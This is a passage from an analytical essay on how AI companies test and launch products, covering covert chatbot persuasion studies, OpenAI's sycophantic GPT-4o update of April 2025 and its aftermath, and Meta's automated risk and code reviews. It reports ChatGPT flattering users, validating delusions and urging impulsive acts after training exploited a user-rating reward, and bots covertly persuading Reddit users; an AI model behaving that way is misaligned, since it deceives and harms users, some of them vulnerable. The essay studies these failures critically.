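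The setting of a persuasion study does matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants, in which a chatbot quietly argued against people's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Studies that have people debate may therefore greatly overstate the danger of covert persuasion. But the experiment also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion without sending bots into an existing community, since its participants used a chatbot built for the purpose.

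Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, obtained informed consent from all participants and approval from review bodies at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They did not tell the 6,923 people targeted for persuasion whether they were talking to a human or an AI. People can therefore consent to a study without knowing the fact that the Zurich researchers said they had to hide.

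The design also produced better evidence about AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to either an AI or a human, and the humans included elite debaters with cash incentives. The AI moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. When the team contacted participants five to ten months after they had talked to the AI, its effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Deltas would miss this decline because they record only what someone thought at the end of an argument.

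The study that obtained consent was less realistic. Participants had chosen to take part, were paid about £12 an hour and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a stranger's bot for that long. The results may not apply to people who would never sign up.

It is also doubtful that disclosure would have ruined the Reddit experiment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as AI had only a small effect on how persuasive it was, while telling people that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested. Members of r/changemyview already know that people who reply are trying to change their minds, so a label would have told them only that the reply came from an AI, which does less to weaken persuasion. However, they could have ignored labelled replies, which paid study participants cannot easily do.

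The moderators say they would have refused permission for the experiment, but that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They also point out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving members. A downloaded copy can't show whether bots would go unnoticed on a live forum, however. According to the Zurich draft, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. But by the time the moderators told members about the experiment, Reddit had already removed about 20 of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service, though not necessarily because it had detected the AI.

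## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was wrong with the new version, but OpenAI released it because users in an A/B test had liked it. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

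### How OpenAI reviewed the update

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and ran several checks on it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
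|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed, but with no test for sycophancy |
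| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI could block a launch based on its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. It also tested for faults such as deception, mainly to track progress. A model could therefore pass every test that could block its launch and still tell ordinary users that their bad ideas were brilliant.

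OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, but nobody had turned the rule into a test that a new version had to pass. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

### How users' ratings came to reward flattery

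In the last stage of training, a chatbot writes replies to prompts, and software scores them using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

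An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users gives them 5 and 9. If w is the share of the total that depends on users' ratings, the scores are:

Honest reply: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w, the weight on signals that favour flattery, is above one-third. If two changes each shift a fifth of the weight towards those signals, only both together raise w above one-third. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that its changes, which also involved the chatbot's memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined.

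The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this predictor proved too easy to exploit. Lambert (2025) explains in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a model trained on several rewards will improve on whichever is easiest to satisfy. He also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, someone who asks whether their own business plan is good is unlikely to judge the answer neutrally.

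### The decision to launch

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers created many versions of the update and narrowed them down to the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

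Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its own, vaguer account, OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

The difference between these accounts matters because managers can check for a specific fault, especially one that the company's own rules forbid, but can't do much with a complaint that a model feels slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results, but then the company had a more useful warning than the one its decision-makers used.

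OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) considers this the company's biggest mistake. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that odd behaviour is common in new models, and that researchers with perhaps hundreds of measurements will naturally trust those over a gut feeling.

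Lambert has a point, since testers also raise false alarms, and OpenAI has not said how often this team had objected to versions that turned out to be fine. But the company could also have delayed the release to find out whether the testers were right. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on one. Users would have lost little by waiting, since they already had a working chatbot. The testers' doubts made such a test more useful, because its result could have changed the decision.

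### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

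The reversal was quick for a product of this size, but the restored version, GG, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted around the time of the reversal that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

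An A/B test only compares a new version with the one it is tested against. If people already have a flattering chatbot, a slightly more flattering one may not look like much of a change, so the chatbot can become much more flattering over several updates without the company ever seeing an alarming result. The company also needs an earlier version that it is willing to return to, or reversing a bad release won't solve the problem.

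Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused most of these crises, because it was available to everyone for only a few days, and the Times describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. Altman had already begun receiving strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

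The cases also don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. Journalists collected them without a comparison group, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. But the cases do suggest that the problem went beyond one bad update, and that OpenAI's checks on earlier versions had missed it too.

### Why the A/B test was misleading

OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, which caused the flattery, and then judged whether the model was better partly by those same ratings. Testing several versions and choosing the most popular made this worse, since the most flattering version had a good chance of being chosen.

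The return rate had a similar weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because they depend on it. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But the finding made it risky to treat extra use as a sign that people were better off.

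The test was also too short to show how constant agreement affects someone over time. OpenAI has not said how long it lasted, but it was probably less than a month, because GG had come out only in late March. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some of the people in the Times investigation were caught up in their conversations for weeks or months.

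OpenAI was unlikely to notice if the test included someone in crisis, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

OpenAI began to publish figures on signs of mental distress among users six months after the update. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The figures cover signs that appear in conversations, whether or not ChatGPT caused them.

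If the 0.07% figure also held in April, it would have meant about 350,000 people a week, but only seven in a test group of 10,000. With seven cases, the company's main difficulty would have been telling whether the update was making people worse, rather than the rule of three, which applies when a test finds no cases.

If HH had raised the share of users showing these signs by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%, 70,000 more people a week would have shown them across all of ChatGPT. In a group of 10,000, the expected number would have risen from 7 to 8.4, well within the range of chance. OpenAI would have needed more than 600,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if HH had doubled the rate, OpenAI would have needed about 34,000 in each group.

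These calculations assume that software can identify the affected users perfectly. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the software recognised 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag about 56 people in a group of 10,000, of whom only six would actually be affected.

The users' ratings would not have helped, because seven people's ratings barely change an average, and someone with a delusion may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that confirms it.

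In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found a related danger without a trial on users. She asked the company's language model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

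### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users volunteer to test some models before launch, in an "alpha" phase. It said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI soon had a test for flattery. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy scores, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, released that August. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement on the fixed test may have come from the model learning to satisfy the scorer. The drop among actual users makes it more likely that the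 improvement was real.

A test for flattery did not cover everything that had gone wrong, and in October OpenAI added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests before release. In these tests, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in only 27% of difficult conversations about mental health and 50% of those involving emotional reliance. An updated version scored 92% and 97%. OpenAI had picked conversations that its models handled badly, so the scores are a poor measure of typical use. Still, they revealed a large weakness in a model that the company had released three months after its promise.

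The release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 shows how OpenAI uses such results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the more conversational version did slightly worse than the model it replaced on the fixed tests for mental health and emotional reliance. Early A/B data suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, with low confidence in both. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating, acknowledging that live measurements of such rare events have "wide error bars" when the A/B test is small.

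The second, GPT-5.3 Instant, did worse than its predecessor on tests for self-harm, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that an online experiment found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. OpenAI launched the model and said it would look into the difference between the two results afterwards.

As in April 2025, a check before release gave a warning, live use did not confirm it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This time, however, OpenAI was measuring harmful replies in live use instead of relying on popularity, and it had built its fixed tests around unusually hard cases. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher than its predecessor on simulated conversations about emotional reliance, 99.2% against 95.2%. But given the company's own warning about small A/B tests, finding no increase in harmful replies was weak evidence that the model was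 safe.

OpenAI has therefore clearly kept its promise to test for more kinds of behaviour. It has also disclosed several faults in its new models, which is how outsiders know about these two decisions. It is harder to tell whether the company now blocks launches over behaviour, because it may have stopped some without saying so.

There is little sign of the opt-in alpha phase. A list of "Alpha models" briefly appeared in ChatGPT, but TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased features, thought this was an accident. In 2026 OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to organisations it selected, and individual users could not apply. That August, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of how a model behaves with users under 18.

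### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and killed himself on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. His parents sued in August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. If so, the company already had software that could detect some signs of distress, and could have used it to compare versions of the chatbot.

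According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI had conceded after the parents sued that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and the number of referrals doesn't show whether they did in Adam's case.

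The Associated Press (2025) reported that seven more suits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. These allegations concern the model's original launch in May 2024. If they are true, OpenAI had put a launch ahead of its staff's warnings at least once before the April 2025 update.

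Later that month, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on matters including sycophancy and the features that keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures to protect its users. Eight more states sued in October.

The prospect of such claims gives a company more reason to consider harm to its users before a launch. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* points out that OpenAI must also disclose an investigation of this size to investors before it sells shares to the public. But liability, like a tax on harm, does little to restrain a company that expects no harm, and in April 2025 OpenAI thought it was making a fairly subtle change.

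### Competition or cheap trials?

There is good evidence that competition was affecting safety work at OpenAI. Two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a new frontier model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved described the testing as less thorough and said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter.

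OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. The quality of testing may therefore not have fallen as much as the time spent on it. Frontier models are very expensive to build, so low building costs can't explain why OpenAI gave its testers less time to test one.

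The April update went wrong in a different way, because OpenAI carried out all its usual checks but gave too little weight to one of them. Neither its own account nor the Times investigation links the launch date to a rival's plans. OpenAI could try out changes very easily, since it had hundreds of millions of users and could restore an old version in about a day. Building the update, however, took a great deal of work, according to the Times. The case is therefore evidence that trial results can displace reviewers' judgement, but not that AI coding tools caused this.

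Competition may still have influenced what the trial measured. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the team running the product. Lambert doubts that OpenAI was deliberately pursuing engagement. He attributes the episode to an error in training and evaluation, and says that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention at all. He may be right about the researchers, but OpenAI could still favour an engaging model if its product team used the return rate to choose among the versions the researchers built.

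The pressure was more explicit by October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "Code Red" two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, according to Fortune (2025). A Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted says he wanted to make more use of one-click feedback from users, the kind of signal that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the increased engagement.

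Both memos came too late to explain the April decision, but they make it more plausible that competition had already shaped the company's goals. Even without a serious rival, OpenAI might have made the same mistake, because it would still have been weighing testers' vague doubts against an A/B test showing that users liked the update. Without the A/B test, OpenAI would have had only the offline scores to weigh against those doubts, and might have taken them more seriously.

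## Meta's product risk reviews, from human panels to automated decisions

OpenAI's testers tried out each update before its release, but in 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, decided that most changes to its products could go ahead without a human reviewer. Meta had built up its reviews over about ten years, partly by choice and partly because the US government required them.

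### How Meta came to review every launch

After the outcry over its emotional contagion study, Facebook (now Meta) set up a process to review research on its users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* introduces a 2016 article in which two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process. They argued that existing ethical guidelines did not always suit research inside companies, and that each company should design its own review process.

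The result resembled the in-house boards Ryan Calo had proposed. But research reviewers examine proposed studies, so a team that launches a feature without studying it may have nothing to submit to them.

Facebook's reviews of the products themselves grew out of its settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme that identified foreseeable risks, including those in product design, and to get an outside assessment every two years. It did not require a review of each product.

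That changed after the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order, for example by letting app developers collect data about users' friends. The FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the company has three main duties when it launches something:

1. Before it introduces any new or modified product, it must review the risks to users' data and the safeguards against them, and record its decision.
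2. If the risk is material, it must also write a report, which has to list any safeguards it knew about but did not adopt, and explain why. This applies to completely new products, for example, and to products that are aimed at minors or use health, financial or biometric data.
3. Every quarter, it must send these reports and a list of all its privacy decisions to its chief executive and an independent assessor.

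The section on reviews does not require a person to carry them out. It also covers only users' data, so a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to diet dangerously could pass a review if it handled the teenager's data properly.

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which covers 2024, reports that each month the company reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices before they shipped. A team of specialists decided whether each project needed changes, and disagreements could go as far as the chief executive. More than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy. Meta had already begun to automate parts of the process by reusing decisions about similar projects.

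The human-run system also had faults. In July 2021 the independent assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC (2023) said these posed substantial risks to the public and proposed to stop Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order. Meta replied that it had spent vast resources on an "industry-leading" programme. WSGR Data Advisor (2023) pointed out that the FTC redacted so much of the public version that outsiders can't tell what the gaps were.

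A dispute over who may change the order has held up the proposed ban on launches. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024), the commissioners concluded that they had the authority to change it. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta was still telling a federal judge that only his court did.

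### A questionnaire and an "instant decision"

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a new system at Meta. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The assessments covered privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of false or violent content.

Until then, risk assessors had to approve a feature before a team could release it to billions of users, and they did nearly all of their work by hand. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks that it has met those requirements and launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or where the team wants more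 advice, but the team decides whether to ask for a human review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Most of the 1,400 monthly reviews may well have concerned minor changes, and even a project that affects teenagers can be trivial, such as moving a button in the parental controls. But a team might also call a project a minor redesign when it changes whom teenagers can message. The reliability of Meta's assurance therefore depends on how the company decides which projects are low-risk.

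Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams were the right people to judge the risks of their own products. Most people on those teams are not privacy experts, he said, and the company evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive thought that faster launches with less scrutiny would let more harm reach people outside the company before anyone stopped it.

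Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could cut duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI because "humans can only do so much". She still wanted people to check the system. Krieger also saw room for some automation, so the two mainly disagreed about how much Meta could use.

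The change may have affected Europeans less. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act sets stricter duties for large platforms. People in Dublin may not review every launch, though. If they do, Meta could compare the results of launching the same feature under human review in Europe and automated review elsewhere.

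### Regulators, job cuts and Meta's later account

Within a week, British campaigners wrote to the communications regulator, Ofcom. In their letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025), they asked Ofcom to say publicly that mostly automated assessments would not normally count as "suitable and sufficient", the standard in British law. The Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, said 24 organisations and experts had signed.

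Ofcom said it was considering the concerns (The Guardian, *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI*, 2025). It added that the staff who complete, review and approve a risk assessment must sign it (Figueiredo, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions*, 2025). Signing makes those staff accountable, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the assessment.

Meta now denied using AI to make any decisions about risk. That is hard to reconcile with what it had told NPR a week earlier, unless it meant that people write the rules and the software only applies them. But applying a rule about teenagers' data requires deciding whether it covers a particular feature, and a mistake in that decision can let a dangerous feature through.

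In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that the company did not say how many, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100. The affected teams seemed to include those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. Michel Protti, who leads product compliance and privacy, told staff that better internal technology had reduced the need for some roles, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

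Protti described the new system publicly in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. He wrote that Meta conducted tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Meta's AI fills in forms, looks up legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Some of this clearly improves on the old system, since a team can fix a problem more easily before it has finished building the product.

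In most cases, Protti wrote, AI does "a first pass" and experts check it for accuracy. He also wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He did not say whether experts check every case or only a sample, and he gave no error rates. His figure does not show that launches have multiplied, because the 1,400 privacy reviews a month already came to nearly 17,000 a year and the newer programme also covers safety and security.

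Governments have since imposed far larger costs on Meta. In August 2026 it agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state that it had hidden evidence that its apps were addictive. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The states negotiated specific changes instead of leaving the remedy to Meta's reviewers. These changes include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, according to Smalley (2026) in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion for misleading the public about its data practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

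Neither case turned on automated review but, like the suits against OpenAI, they give the company a financial reason to review its products carefully.

### What a company can do when launches outgrow its reviewers

A company with more launches than its reviewers can handle can hire more reviewers, reserve them for the riskiest projects, automate some of their work or let projects through unreviewed. Meta first hired thousands of people, then automated some of the work and reserved human reviewers for the riskiest projects. If the automated check is poor, though, many projects get almost no effective review.

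Meta was already automating reviews in April and May 2025, months before the improvement in coding models that Willison dates to November, so easier coding probably did not cause the original change. Allyn and Bond point to growing competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI. However, Meta could already run trials easily, and it says it relaxed review first for low-risk decisions, as one would expect if that ease were the cause.

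AI put more obvious pressure on Meta's code reviewers. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change submitted by a person doubled in length in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

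The company responded with RADAR, a system that approves some code changes automatically. It first excludes certain kinds of code, such as open-source projects and code covered by financial reporting rules. A model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, such as an outage, and a language model reads the code. The language model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must classify every part of the change as a safe kind, such as adding tests or removing unused code. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

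By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and put 332,000 into use. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures mostly show that Meta is good at picking safe changes, because RADAR was supposed to handle the easy ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

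They also mention in a footnote that experts reviewed the incidents and apparently found none that a human reviewer would have caught. This is closer to the evidence needed, because it concerns what would have happened under the old system. But the experts were judging with hindsight.

### Who decides what is low-risk?

RADAR bases its classification on the code itself, the programmer's role and, for some automated tools, a record of past incidents and reversals, rather than leaving the decision to the programmer. For product reviews, by contrast, Meta relies on answers from the team that wants to launch. That team can make an honest mistake about its own project, such as not realising that a new group chat would let strangers contact children.

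Even for code, "low-risk" depends on the cut-off managers choose. The risk model ranks changes against each other, and for some automated tools Meta moved the cut-off from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Because the ranking is relative, half of all changes would still fall within that cut-off even if AI agents made every change more dangerous. Individual parts of the company can also set their own cut-offs, and one effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by bots.

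An earlier Meta study, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), measured how well such a ranking works by calculating how many severe faults the company would catch if it held back the riskiest changes. The last column below uses the study's estimates of how much better language models did than the older statistical model.

| Share of changes held back | Severe faults caught by older model | Severe faults caught by language models |
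|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | About 26% |
| 10% | 28% | About 42% |
| 50% | 85% | About 89% |

The ranking is far better than chance, but more than half of the severe faults were outside the riskiest tenth of changes. Adams and colleagues later gave 60% as an example of the share the model could catch by flagging 10% of changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video found 79% of risky changes in past data. Its developers expected it to exempt most safe changes from blanket freezes during live events "without compromising safety", although it missed about a fifth of the risky ones.

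Product risks are probably harder to rank than the risk of an outage. An outage shows up quickly, and engineers can often trace it to a particular change, so they can train a model on many past examples. A feature that slowly makes some teenagers more anxious doesn't leave a record that engineers could use in the same way.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 projects, of which 100 are harmful, and its overworked reviewers catch 50 of the harmful ones. It then automates 900 of the reviews. If it sorts projects as well as in the 60% example, people still review 60 of the harmful projects and the machine reviews the other 40. The share of those 40 that the machine must catch to keep the total at 50 depends on what the reviewers do with the time they have gained.

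| Harmful projects sent to people | If reviewers still catch half of them | If extra time lets reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | Machine must catch 50% of the rest | Machine must catch 20% |
| 10 of 100, no better than chance | Machine must catch 50% of the rest | Machine must catch 48% |

Automation can therefore make review safer even when the machine reviews much less well than a person, but only if the company sorts its projects well and gives reviewers more time for the difficult ones. This is the best argument for Meta's system, but the job cuts weaken it, because a company that uses automation to employ fewer reviewers may leave each of them as busy as before.

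### How Meta could show that the system works

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argue that no such system can work because AI only repeats patterns from its training and so can't identify new risks. This is too strong, because a current language model can point out a danger in a feature that nobody has reviewed before. They also warn that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve. That is a serious worry because the company reuses earlier reviews.

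Their main example shows that human approval doesn't guarantee safety either. Meta's rules for its chatbots allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The company's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved those rules, and Meta changed them only after journalists reported on them. A fair test should therefore compare the automated system with the human reviewers it replaced.

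One way to do this would be to give a random sample of automated approvals to specialists who don't know what the system decided. The sample would have to be large. If Meta automated 90% of 1,400 reviews a month, that would be about 15,000 a year. If specialists examined 300 and found no serious mistake, then by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 150 bad launches a year. To lower that limit to 15, they would have to examine 3,000, a fifth of the total, and again find no serious mistake. They would also need to compare the questionnaires with the finished products, since the system can't be expected to spot a risk the team left out.

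The specialists might miss the same problems as the system, so Meta should also test it on old proposals that people approved and later regretted. One candidate is the public feed in its AI app, where many users did not realise that others could read their questions about health or legal problems. The test would show little if the model's training data included news coverage of the feed. Meta could avoid that problem by inventing new proposals with hidden faults and giving the same ones to human reviewers. It would also have to include harmless proposals, because otherwise a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

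Meta says it audits its automated decisions, so it may already have some of these results. The independent assessor could also get them without waiting for Meta to publish. Under the 2020 order, the assessor receives a list of every privacy decision each quarter and must do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers tell it. It could have specialists review a random sample of those decisions blind, though the order gives it no such role for risks to teenagers' mental health or the spread of false information.

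## Software written by AI agents: Moltbook and Amazon

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened to the public in January 2026 with no human reviewers, unlike Meta, which had reviewers whose work it could automate. Five weeks later, Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours. Amazon disputed press reports that linked AI coding tools to a series of such failures.

### Moltbook, a site with no reviewer

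AI agents are language models that can use other software, for example to send email or edit files. Matt Schlicht, whose company sells shopping agents, wanted his own agent to do something more ambitious than manage his to-do list, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He described a forum like Reddit where only agents could post, and the agent built it. Schlicht said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it.

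Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Schlicht began work on January 28 and that the site claimed 1.5 million agents as users five days later. Lichtenberg gives January 28 as the launch date, while an unofficial summary of an interview with Schlicht, TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026), says he built it over a weekend. On any of these accounts, Schlicht released the first working version to the public within days, and that release served as its trial.

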